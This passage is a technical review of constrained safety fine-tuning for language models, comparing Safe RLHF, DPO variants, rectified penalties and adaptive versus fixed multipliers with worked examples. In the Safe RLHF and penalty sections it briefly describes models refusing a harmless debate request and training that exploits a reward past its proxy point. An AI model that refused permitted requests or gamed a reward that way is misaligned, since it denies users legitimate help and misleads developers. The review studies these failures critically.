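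Even with the right λ, DPO may not produce the policy in the formula. Its loss depends only on how the odds between the two responses in a pair change, not on their total probability. Suppose we add an unlabelled third response with cost +3 to the two-response example. A policy that gives the safe response 30% of the time, the harmful one 10% and the new one 60% has the ideal three-to-one ratio for the labelled pair, so it minimises the loss. Its average cost is +1.8, well above the threshold. PPO would sample the third response during training and penalise it.

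Liu and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence of such a mismatch. Their models' average cost fell by about 15 per unit of λ. With β = 0.1, the average cost under the formula's policy would fall at that rate only if the cost had a variance of 1.5 among responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues report a spread of 12 to 17 around the average cost. Differences between prompts explain part of this spread, but they would have to explain nearly all of it for the trained models to match the formula.

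The researchers deal with these problems mainly by measuring the trained policy. *One-Shot Safety Alignment* compares predicted with measured safety, and the close match suggests that the errors were small for that model and those margins. Constrained DPO and adaptive PD-DPO measure the cost of each new policy and then adjust λ. This can correct a mismatch, but it brings back a slow version of the loop. For mismatched prompts, Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the prompts and using a value near the top of the range. They offer this as a practical precaution, without a proof.

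It is less clear whether these methods can match reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that Beaver-v3 performs better than PD-DPO, but they present PD-DPO as a method that gives up some quality to use much less memory. PD-DPO with a fixed λ runs on one 96-gigabyte processor, whereas Safe RLHF used eight processors with 80 gigabytes each. Chittepu and colleagues compared SafeDPO and Safe RLHF more directly by retraining both from the same three-billion-parameter models. They wrote their own version of SafeDPO because they believed it had no public code, although Du and colleagues had run some. On the Llama model, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both separate reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini's ratings. SafeDPO is the simplest of the DPO methods and has no multiplier, so this result does not show how MoCAN or constrained DPO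 would compare with Safe RLHF if trained on the same model and data.

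## Fixed penalties that act only on violations

MoCAN and PeCAN avoid adjusting λ during training by calculating it first. Another approach keeps PPO and chooses the weight in advance, but reshapes the penalty so that the exact weight matters much less. A rectified penalty charges the policy only while it exceeds the limit:

maximise over π:  E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ reference) − w·max(0, violation)

The rectified penalty has a constant weight w but is zero when the policy is within the limit, so the policy can become more helpful until it reaches that limit. An ordinary fixed weight keeps pushing the cost down even when the policy is well within the limit, which sacrifices helpfulness for more safety than the constraint requires. With an adaptive multiplier λ, the pressure to reduce cost also weakens once the policy meets the constraint, but only gradually, as λ falls.

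### Why any large enough weight gives the same policy

In the two-response example with β = 1, there is no penalty below p = 0.25, and raising p improves the objective. At p = 0.25, the objective is still rising at a rate of 2 + ln 3, or about 3.10, per unit of p. Beyond that point, the penalty reduces this rate by 4w. If w is above 3.10/4, or about 0.775, the objective peaks exactly at the limit.

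| Weight | p, ordinary weight | Average cost | p, rectified penalty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +1.00 |
| 0.775 | 0.250 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.52 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.002 | −0.99 | 0.250 | 0.00 |

The critical weight of 0.775 is the right multiplier, and this is no coincidence. Write F for the reward minus the KL penalty, F* for its best value under the constraint, and λ* for the right multiplier. If the duality gap is zero, no policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds F*, so F is at most F* + λ*·violation. It follows that

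F − w·max(0, violation) ≤ F* − (w − λ*)·max(0, violation)

If the penalty weight w is greater than λ*, any policy that breaks the limit scores less than F*, the score of the constrained solution. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight gives the constrained solution. A purely quadratic penalty is not exact, so the augmented Lagrangian also needs a multiplier.

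The kink also helps with some non-convex problems. No weight on the ordinary penalty solves the earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, but a large enough weight on the rectified penalty does. For ε = 0.5, any weight above √3 (about 1.73) is enough.

A developer still doesn't know λ*, but now needs only an upper bound on it. Any policy strictly below the limit provides one. λ* is at most the gap between the best unconstrained value of F and that policy's F, divided by how far the policy is below the limit. In the two-response example, the policy that never gives the harmful response has F = 0.31 and is 1 below the limit, and the best unconstrained value is 2.43, so any weight above 2.13 is large enough. For a language model, both values of F would be estimates, but adding a generous margin to the weight would do no harm as long as training could measure the violation exactly.

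### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues built their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), on this penalty in October 2025. They object that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords, that tuning λ takes a lot of compute, that the Lagrangian method's guarantees cover only an average over iterations, and that no guarantee holds for a fixed λ. The last objection is fair when λ is chosen without knowing the right value. They also claim that λ needs tuning for each prompt, but their constraint limits an average over prompts and so has a single multiplier. Tuning takes a lot of compute because runs must be repeated to find good settings; updating the multiplier itself takes almost none.

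The CS-RLHF update follows the gradient

(gradient of reward) − w·(1 if violation > 0, otherwise 0)·(gradient of cost)

with the usual KL penalty added. In each batch, the algorithm averages the costs and subtracts the threshold. If the result is positive, PPO trains on both reward and cost, with weight w on the cost. Otherwise it trains on the reward alone. There is no division by 1 + w. The method still needs a cost model and estimates of the cost advantage, so it saves little memory compared with Safe RLHF. (The printed training loss has the wrong sign on the cost term and would reward harm. The objective itself has the right one.)

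The main theorem assumes that no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value. If the penalty weight w is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for the penalised objective exceeds the threshold by at most ε, and its reward is at least that of the constrained solution. The limit on the violation holds because a policy that exceeded the threshold by more than ε would score below R_max − w·ε, which is at most zero, while the constrained solution incurs no penalty and scores at least zero.

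That last step requires the constrained solution's reward to be non-negative, which the stated assumption doesn't ensure. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires twice the weight. Including the KL penalty raises the required weight further.

The theorem rests on weaker assumptions than the exact-penalty result but gives a weaker guarantee. It requires neither convexity nor a zero duality gap, and a developer can know R_max in advance. But it allows a small violation at any finite weight, and the weight it gives can be far larger than necessary. In the two-response example, where R_max is 3, the theorem gives a weight of 30 to limit the violation to 0.1, although a weight of 0.775 already removes the violation entirely.

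The published runs used w = 20 and clipped scores at 50. If rewards can reach 50, the theorem guarantees only that the violation is at most 2.5. This bound does not restrict the violation, because the CS-RLHF cost is a probability between 0 and 1.

"Certifiable" here refers only to a bound on the average cost, as measured by the cost model, of a policy that perfectly maximises the penalised objective. PPO may not find that policy, and the bound does not cover any single response or jailbreak prompt (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). The guarantee also does not involve a statistical test of the finished model, as HC-RLHF's does.

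A second guarantee does cover single responses. At the time of use, the model generates N candidate responses, and the system picks the one with the highest r − w·max(0, c − threshold). If at least one candidate is within the threshold and w meets the same condition as before, the chosen response exceeds the threshold by at most ε. This guarantee needs no assumption about training, but it still relies on the cost model. A simpler rule, which discards every candidate above the threshold and picks the most helpful of the rest, gives the same guarantee with ε = 0 and needs no weight.

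In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidate responses per prompt, a human expert judged 73 of the responses selected from the CS-RLHF model both safe and helpful, compared with 44 from the Safe RLHF model.

### Switching the penalty with noisy batches

The sign of the violation determines whether the penalty applies, but training has to estimate that sign from a batch. Near the threshold, the estimated sign will often be wrong.

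Suppose that in the two-response example with β = 1, the policy moves in small steps, and a separate batch of 16 responses determines at each step whether the penalty applies. The policy settles where the average push from the penalty balances the reward and KL terms. The table gives the calculated probability of the harmful response at that point.

| Weight w | Violation known exactly | Violation estimated from 16 responses |
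|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 34% |
| 5 | 25% | 19% |
| 20 | 25% | 13% |
| 100 | 25% | 9% |

At p = 0.25, about 37% of such batches would have an average cost above zero. With w = 20, the average weight on the cost would be 7.4, nearly ten times what is needed, so the policy moves away from the limit until false alarms become rare. With w = 1, the average weight would be 0.37, which is too low to hold the policy at the limit. The choice of weight therefore matters again, and even a weight above the right multiplier may be too low.

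Larger batches help, and with 128 responses and w = 20, the harmful response settles at about 19%. A moving average of the cost would also help, but it would lag behind the current cost. An adaptive multiplier is less affected by this problem because it changes only slightly after each batch, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

Even with an exact estimate, the gradient's magnitude jumps at the threshold. With w = 20, the downward push on p just above the limit is about 25 times the upward push just below it. PPO's clipping limits how far a single batch can move the policy, but the reward has little influence while the penalty is active. If refusing is the easiest way to lower the cost, a large weight will teach the model to refuse.

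When Pandit and colleagues varied the penalty weight between 3 and 10 during training, only about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts scored as safe. A fixed weight of 30 made every response score as safe, but many became much less helpful. With an exact penalty and exact costs, raising the weight beyond the right multiplier would have made no difference. The researchers present a fixed weight as a way to avoid tuning and unstable multipliers, but they acknowledge that the right weight depends on the task and suggest looking for a stable way to adapt it.

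### Certifiable Safe RLHF against Safe RLHF

CS-RLHF replaces both the cost model and the penalty used in Safe RLHF, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which change matters. Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a policy for each of the four combinations of cost model and penalty, and tested them on 200 prompts from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. Both people and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

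| Cost model | Training method | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 points with the Safe RLHF cost model and by 20.5 points with the CS-RLHF cost model. On the researchers' own prompts, the gains were 6.3 and 18.3 points. The larger gains are too large to be explained by the choice of prompts, and human judgments closely match the classifier's. These results are better evidence than the paper's headline claim of a fivefold improvement, which comes from 120 jailbreak prompts. On those prompts, the CS-RLHF cost model itself classified 106 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe,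 compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's.

The table doesn't show that rectifying the penalty caused the gains. The exact-penalty result implies that, for the same cost model and threshold, both training methods have the same ideal policy if w is large enough. A 20-point gap must therefore come from the settings or from how close each run got to that policy.

The threshold is one possible explanation for CS-RLHF's extra safety. The listed values are −0.4 and −0.5, but a cost between 0 and 1 is always above them. If taken literally, these values would keep the penalty on at all times, and the experiment would have tested an ordinary fixed weight of 20. This may only be a difference in sign convention, since the paper elsewhere treats 0.5 as the border between safe and unsafe. If it isn't, the constant penalty would be expected to produce the extra safety.

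The comparison also depends on how the Lagrangian baseline's multiplier, λ, was set. The CS-RLHF paper's tables list settings for CS-RLHF but not for the Lagrangian runs. A cost that varies only between 0 and 1 needs a much larger multiplier than Safe RLHF's original cost, which varied by ten points or more. If the Lagrangian runs started at Safe RLHF's usual λ = 1, they initially gave the cost a twentieth of the weight that CS-RLHF used throughout, and a short run might not have made up the difference. A fair test would give both methods the same threshold and try several starting values and step sizes for λ.

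### Rectified Policy Optimization

CS-RLHF averages costs over a batch before rectifying, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, rectify each response's cost before averaging. They require every response to have a cost of at most zero, which is equivalent to requiring the average of max(0, c) to be zero. Batch B in the earlier example now fails because only its one harmful response counts, so the rectified average is 2.

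Their algorithm, RePO, repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates a batch of responses, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. The algorithm separates the responses with costs of at most zero from the rest.
3. PPO trains on reward alone for the safe responses, and on (reward − λ·cost)/(1 + λ) for the unsafe ones.
4. The weight λ rises by a step size times the batch's average rectified cost, up to a ceiling.

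Peng and colleagues can't rectify the cost advantages directly, because an advantage is measured relative to expectation, and a response can be safer than expected but still harmful. Sorting responses by the cost itself avoids this problem. It also keeps a large λ from outweighing the reward for safe responses, whose helpfulness still counts at full weight. But the update only approximates the rectified objective, since safe responses get no credit for being safe.

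Unlike the fixed weight in CS-RLHF, λ can increase during training, but it never decreases. Peng and colleagues call it a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. They point out that a rectified cost is never negative, so no policy can satisfy their constraint with strict inequality, and the usual argument for a zero duality gap may fail.

For the same reason, the exact-penalty result doesn't carry over. In the two-response example with β = 1, the harmful response has a rectified cost of 3 and the safe one has zero, so the probability of the harmful response is p = σ(2 − 3λ). This is 27% for λ = 1 and 1.8% for λ = 2, but it never reaches zero. With perfect training, λ would keep rising more and more slowly, which is one reason to set a ceiling on it. In practice, a moderately large λ is enough.

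Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with a ceiling of 15 and Llama-3.2-3B with a ceiling of 80. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise version of DPO. The costs and rewards in the table come from Safe RLHF's released models, which also guided training. GPT-4o judged responses to a different set of prompts, mostly dangerous, hateful or malicious requests.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
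|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | +6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | +7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | +4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

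RePO was the safest method on both models without losing reward, and GPT-4o's ratings suggest that the safety gain did not come only from exploiting the cost model. However, none of the test sets was designed to measure refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain could reflect excessive caution.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification because they consider it the main difference between the methods. But on Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1 as the Safe RLHF model without retraining it. On Llama, they trained both, but RePO's learning rate was two and a half times that of Safe RLHF, and RePO also scaled the reward term down to a twentieth. They ran SACPO with its developers' settings for a different model, which may explain why it did so badly on Llama. The baselines therefore don't seem to have had the same tuning as RePO.

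Another experiment isolates the offsetting problem better. The researchers chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. They ran each method five times. The average cost already met Safe RLHF's constraint, so the method did not require any further reduction. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO.

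This is convincing evidence that a limit of zero on the average can allow many harmful responses. A Safe RLHF developer could lower the threshold, as Dai and colleagues did after their first round. Peng and colleagues kept it at zero, so their results don't show whether a stricter limit on the average would have worked as well.

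## Adaptive multipliers compared with fixed weights in experiments

In theory, the only advantage of an adaptive multiplier over a fixed weight is that it finds the right value during training. The constrained problem is convex in the response probabilities, so a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same policy. If the adaptive method does better in an experiment, either the fixed weights tested did not include the right value, or the runs took different paths and stopped before they reached the shared solution.

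The two-response example shows how much the path can matter. Here β = 1, the policy starts with both responses equally likely, and each step closes 5% of the gap between the current log-odds and the best log-odds for the current weight. One run keeps the weight fixed at the right value, 0.775. The other starts there but updates the weight by the plain rule with a step size of 0.05.

| Step | Harmful responses, fixed weight | Harmful responses, adaptive | Adaptive λ |
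|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.775 |
| 14 | 36% | 25% | 1.15 |
| 31 | 29% | 15% | 0.92 |
| Eventually | 25% | 25% | 0.775 |

The adaptive run reaches the limit much sooner because the early violations raise λ. It then overshoots and becomes too cautious. The adaptive model would look much safer in a comparison after 31 steps, although both runs are converging to the same policy.

### Safe RLHF's three rounds

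The most widely cited results come from Dai and colleagues, who fine-tuned Alpaca-7B over three rounds to produce Beaver-v3 and reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%.

GPT-4 and human evaluators also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the team converted the win rates into Elo scores, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. The last two columns give the win rates that Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B imply on that scale.

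| Quality | Elo gain, GPT-4 | Elo gain, people | Implied win rate, GPT-4 | Implied win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +244.91 | +363.86 | 80% | 89% |
| Harmlessness | +268.31 | +237.98 | 82% | 80% |

These gains are large, and because helpfulness and harmlessness improved together, they are good evidence for the whole procedure. But the multiplier was only one of many things that changed. Each round also used new labels, new reward and cost models and, from the second round on, new attack prompts. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so the final model had trained on prompts much like some of its test prompts.

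The training settings also changed between rounds: the threshold became stricter, and the weight on imitating ordinary instruction-following examples fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference for the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed. With the same data and settings, a fixed weight in place of the adaptive multiplier might have produced much of the same improvement. Testing this would require running all three rounds with a fixed weight and collecting new labels along the way, because annotators labelled responses from whichever model was in training.

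Helpfulness rose in the third round while harmlessness stayed about the same. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier. In their view, the model was already safe enough, so training concentrated on preserving that level of safety. This explanation fits how the method should behave, but the new data could also account for the result.

Some of the safety gain may also come from excessive caution. One of the team's attack prompts is a request for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2, the second-round model, lists several, while Beaver-v3 refuses and argues for accessible education. The team presents Beaver-v2's answer as a successful attack, but a student preparing for a debate could reasonably ask the same question.

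### The sweep of seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also compared the adaptive multiplier with fixed weights. They trained models on r − ν·c with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. They report that weights of 0.5 or less put too much emphasis on helpfulness, while weights of 5 or more put too much on harmlessness. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did. The paper gives these results only in a chart.

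The seven weights are widely spaced. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used for Safe RLHF, a weight of 0.527 produces the harmful response the permitted 25% of the time. A weight of 0.5 produces it half the time, a weight of 1 almost never, and none of the seven comes close to 25%. In a language model that answers many different prompts, the rate of harmful responses would change more gradually with the weight, but the best weight could still lie between two of those tested.

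The wide spacing between the fixed weights can't fully explain Safe RLHF's advantage. The researchers drew a curve through the fixed-weight results to estimate the trade-offs other weights would reach, and they argue that Safe RLHF does better than the moderate weights. If Safe RLHF lies beyond the curve, testing more closely spaced weights would not close the gap. But under convex theory, no fully trained policy can lie beyond the curve, and a perfect adaptive run would end up on it.

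Different handling of the KL penalty might explain part of the gap. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ and keeps the KL weight constant, while the published formula for fixed weights has no such division. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary KL penalty, then relative to the combined weight on reward and cost, their penalty was less than a fifth as strong as Safe RLHF's at ν = 10 and about a fiftieth as strong at ν = 100. Models trained with these large weights could then have drifted much further from Alpaca-7B, and this drift could have made their text worse for reasons unrelated to the balance between helpfulness and harm. This matters less at weights of 1 and 2, where the two versions of the penalty are more alike.

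The choice of final model also matters. For every method, the team tested several saved versions from the run and picked one using a small human evaluation together with reward and cost models. Although this procedure was the same for all methods, the saved versions of an adaptive run come from different values of λ, so choosing among them also means choosing among trade-offs, whereas those of a fixed-weight run differ only in how long they have trained.

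GPT-4's instructions may also have favoured Safe RLHF. The prompt for judging harmlessness lists the 14 categories of harm, but also includes an instruction that an already safe response should try to offer more helpful information. A short refusal could therefore be judged worse on harmlessness than a safe answer with more content, which would penalise models trained with large weights if they refuse often. GPT-4's scores also differed from people's in the three-round evaluation, by 30 Elo points on harmlessness and 119 on helpfulness. The researchers call the two nearly consistent, but a 119-point difference is large enough to matter when two methods are close.

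Finally, the paper mentions no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, which determines the responses the model samples, so one run per weight isn't enough to distinguish a small advantage from luck. The sweep convincingly shows that the extreme weights did badly in the expected directions, and that one adaptive run reached a good balance without a search. It is much weaker evidence that an adaptive multiplier beats the best fixed weight.

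Even without such an advantage, an adaptive multiplier could save enough training time to be worthwhile. A round of Safe RLHF took 10 to 20 hours of training on eight processors. Seven fixed-weight runs of the same length would take 70 to 140 hours, and the best weight might still fall between the ones tested. The adaptive method's own settings also need some tuning, so it would reduce training time by less than a factor of seven.

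### Stopping a reward before it misleads

Moskovitz and colleagues tested adaptive multipliers on a different problem, which was to keep training from raising a reward past its proxy point, the score beyond which higher scores no longer mean better text. When there are several reward models, each has its own proxy point, and a fixed weighted sum still rewards the policy for exceeding it.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the words and phrasing matched the real next line, and the other whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of word choice and variety, rather than by asking people. They first trained models on each reward alone, with no KL penalty and five runs per reward. As either reward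 rose, the quality average improved and then fell.

They then fitted a surface to all these runs, modeling quality as a function of the two rewards, and used its peak as the pair of targets. This pair differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the rewards are correlated and raising one tends to change the other. In later training, the joint targets gave better results than the separate ones.

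The table lists the four new methods alongside ordinary PPO.

| Method | What training favours | Condition on the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High rewards, combined with fixed weights | None |
| PPO-SAT | Rewards close to their targets, combined with fixed weights | None beyond the objective |
| All-PPO | High rewards | Each at or below its target |
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the original model | Each at or above its target |
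| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the original model | Each equal to its target |

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the best weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten initial runs of each method. Finding the targets had also taken ten runs, so the search budgets were equal. In the main comparison, with five runs per method, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The μ-PPO runs kept raising the intent reward beyond its target, as μ-PPO's condition permits, which may explain the small difference.

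All-PPO was less successful, even though it kept both rewards below their targets. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, in which the objective pushes the rewards up while the constraints push them down. This matters for the comparison with fixed weights because All-PPO's objective is the most like ordinary PPO's, and adding adaptive multipliers to it was not enough. The two successful methods also changed the objective, from earning as much reward as possible to staying close to the original model.

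The baseline kept its weights on the two rewards constant, but adjusted its KL weight much like a multiplier, raising it when the policy moved too far from the original model and lowering it otherwise. The experiment therefore compares choices of what to constrain, as well as adaptive and fixed weights.

Training for longer gave clearer evidence for the adaptive approach. Moskovitz and colleagues used settings tuned for 128,000 steps to train PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs each. Quality was more stable with ξ-PPO. A fixed weight that works well for one training length can be wrong for another, because the policy keeps increasing its reward after that reward has stopped tracking quality. A multiplier that holds the reward at its target removes the incentive to increase it further.

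The targets still have to be chosen well. Setting both 10% lower made quality rise faster at first but level off at a lower value. Setting them 10% higher also reduced quality, because the policy optimized the rewards beyond their useful range. The developer has to search for targets instead of weights, but targets at least have a meaning that the developer can check against measured quality.

To avoid the preliminary runs, the researchers also adjusted the targets during training with Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free search method. It keeps a small set of candidate target pairs, measures the quality each gives, and replaces poor candidates with new ones. A single run of 256,000 steps performed strongly, whereas ten ordinary runs of 128,000 steps take 1.28 million steps before the final training begins. But the range of reachable targets was small, and the researchers acknowledge that the starting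 candidates may already have included a reasonable pair.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that adjusting the policy and the multipliers together may itself help. They point out that fixing the multipliers at their optimal values doesn't guarantee the right policy. This is true of the two-response example without a KL penalty, where every policy scores the same at λ = 0.5. The argument is less convincing for ξ-PPO, whose main objective is the KL divergence. With that term, the best policy for a given set of weights is unique in principle, so training fully with the right fixed weights should be enough to find it. One could test this by training again from the start with the multipliers fixed at their final values from a successful ξ-PPO run.

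The experiment is better replicated than Safe RLHF's sweep and compares fairly against fixed weights. But GPT-2 is small, the quality measure is automatic, and neither reward concerns harm. The experiment is fairly good evidence that targets can prevent a policy from exploiting a reward, but only indirect evidence about safety limits.

### Fixed and adaptive multipliers in simulated robots

The most systematic comparison comes from simulated robotics. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a range of fixed multipliers λ and plotted average return and cost against λ. They took the right fixed value to be the λ at which the smoothed cost curve crosses the cost limit, and compared it with multipliers updated during training by plain gradient ascent or PID control.

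The first version of the study used four navigation tasks, in which a simple robot must reach goals, press buttons, push objects or move around a circle without entering forbidden areas. The cost limit was 25, and each result in the main comparison averaged ten runs. The right multiplier differed between tasks, and the return fell quickly above it, so a value that worked for one task did not reliably work for another. The plain adaptive rule matched the best fixed multiplier on the circle and goal tasks and outperformed it on the button and push tasks.

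Spoor and colleagues attribute the better results to the different paths the agents took during training. The adaptive multiplier also oscillated. In a comparison with six runs per setting, PID control could reduce the oscillations, but it needed careful tuning and did not consistently increase return.

A revised version added four tasks in which robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit, and tested two cost limits per task. It used 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. The counts below cover all 16 combinations of task and limit.

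| Result, by average over ten runs | Fixed λ | Plain rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost within the limit | 9 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Highest return among methods within the limit | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining case, the goal task with a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. The plain rule's four violations were also small, with average costs of 25.4 to 27.8 against a limit of 25. The fixed multiplier missed the limit by more, both above and below, as these examples show. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost.

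| Task | Cost limit | Fixed λ | Plain rule | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 45.2, cost 4.8 | 41.8, cost 19.9 | 46.1, cost 23.4 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8, cost 14.1 | 5.6, cost 26.7 | 5.4, cost 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0, cost 28.1 | 4.4, cost 25.4 | 5.5, cost 20.4 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 25 | 1,292, cost 6.3 | 1,683, cost 24.5 | 1,444, cost 26.6 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 400 | 4,023, cost 506 | 2,727, cost 323 | 2,204, cost 377 |

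The results suggest that much of the adaptive advantage comes from keeping the cost near the limit. On the hopper task, the fixed multiplier used only a quarter of the permitted cost and earned less return, as expected of a weight set too high. On the ant task, it earned far more return but exceeded the cost limit. The revised results also make it less clear that adaptive updates can beat a correctly chosen fixed weight. On the button task, the plain update rule earned more return than the fixed multiplier, but at nearly twice the cost. On the push task, it earned less return at a slightly lower cost.

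The fixed multiplier missed its target partly because the researchers read it from a smoothed curve, as they acknowledge. A more fundamental reason may be that no fixed weight gives an average cost of exactly 25. They trained without an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, and without a KL penalty to keep the agents near a reference model, so the problem could be the same as in the two-response example without a KL penalty.

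In the runs with fixed multipliers, the training code rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, an idea from Stooke and colleagues. The actual weight on the cost therefore changed with the gradients during a run, even though λ stayed constant. These runs didn't maximise any single weighted sum, so the theorem about the right fixed weight doesn't strictly apply to them.

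The comparison with PID is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The revised study tested PID at only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, while the plain rule had a step size of 0.035. By the published formulas, the plain rule responds 350 times as strongly to a lasting violation. With a violation of 25, PID's proportional term adds only 0.0025 to λ. The experiment mainly compares a fast multiplier with a slow one and gives little evidence about the damping from a larger proportional term.

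### Why the cost limit changes the result

Spoor and colleagues also used the fixed-weight runs to plot the best return against the cost. The slope of this curve is the shadow price from the first section, the extra return an agent gains when the limit is relaxed slightly. On some tasks, the curve is steep at low costs and nearly flat at higher ones, so only a strict limit sacrifices much return. The best method changed with the limit as well as the task, so the researchers recommend testing every method at several limits, in both steep and flat regions of the curve.

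The curve for the hopper is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again after that. Fully trained fixed-weight policies couldn't produce this shape, because their curve can only become flatter as the cost rises. If it became steeper again, a mixture of a low-cost policy and a high-cost one would beat the policies in between. Smoothing, noise, or the rescaled gradients may be responsible. The shape could also mean that some agents stopped at policies that further training would improve, in which case the path of training affects the outcome.

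Results also varied widely between runs. The fixed multiplier's return on the ant task with a limit of 25 averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least one run probably failed badly. Individual runs can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. Spoor and colleagues suggest that practitioners might set a stricter limit in training than they need in use. Because runs can vary this much, a comparison based on one run per weight, as Safe RLHF's seems to be, can easily mislead.

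In the study, tracing the fixed-weight curves took 250 runs per task, with ten runs at each of 25 weights, while the plain rule needed ten runs for each limit. Once a curve exists, though, a developer can read off a weight for any limit in its range, without the new run that an adaptive multiplier would require.

### How far this carries over to language models

Of the navigation results, the difficulty of guessing a good weight probably carries over best to language models. The right multiplier depended on the task and the limit, even though the training code put reward and cost gradients on a common scale. Scores from separately trained reward and cost models have no common scale, so a good weight for one language model is unlikely to be a safe default for another. Ji and colleagues' results with fixed multipliers on an image-and-text model also suggest this.

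The claim that adaptive training follows a better path may apply less well to language models. The robots learned from scratch, and a penalty that is too strong early on can stop an agent from exploring at all. A language model can already produce both helpful and safe responses when fine-tuning starts, and the KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. Fine-tuning runs are also much shorter. The robots went through 1,750 rounds of training (35 million steps in batches of 20,000), compared with about 300 steps in Safe RLHF's first round. An adaptive multiplier has less time to settle in a short run, so the final model depends more on where in an oscillation the run stops.

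Beaver-v1 may not have solved its constrained problem exactly. The first round's threshold was zero, but later studies by Liu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues measured average costs of about −12 for the released model. They used different prompts from those in training, and their cost model may not have matched the one used in the first round. Still, such a low value suggests that the model was safer than the constraint required. In an exact solution, λ would fall to zero before the policy gave up helpfulness for unneeded safety. The run's good results therefore can't be credited to solving the constrained problem exactly.

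Cost is also measured differently. A simulator counts collisions and speeding exactly, whereas a cost model makes errors that no multiplier can correct.

In Du and colleagues' language-model experiments with primal-dual DPO, a fixed λ of 3 did better than the adaptive version at their chosen threshold. Pandit and colleagues also got safer responses from a fixed penalty on violations than from Lagrangian training, although differences in settings may explain this. Neither result shows that fixed weights are better in general, but they make Safe RLHF's sweep less conclusive.

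### Replications and developers' practice

Several groups have since retrained Safe RLHF on other models, mostly to test a new method against it. Chittepu and colleagues name HC-RLHF, RAD and SafeDPO as follow-ups. These studies confirm that other researchers can make the Lagrangian loop work, including on newer models with about three billion parameters. But they compare kinds of constraint rather than repeat the seven-weight sweep, so the sweep's central claim still rests mainly on the original experiment.

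Many of the follow-ups are also not fully independent because they reuse Safe RLHF's data or released models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, scores helpfulness with the Safe RLHF team's reward model. The paper evaluates the penalised objective on a separate batch of prompts, which is a sensible check on convergence. However, a flaw in the shared reward model would affect both training and the check.

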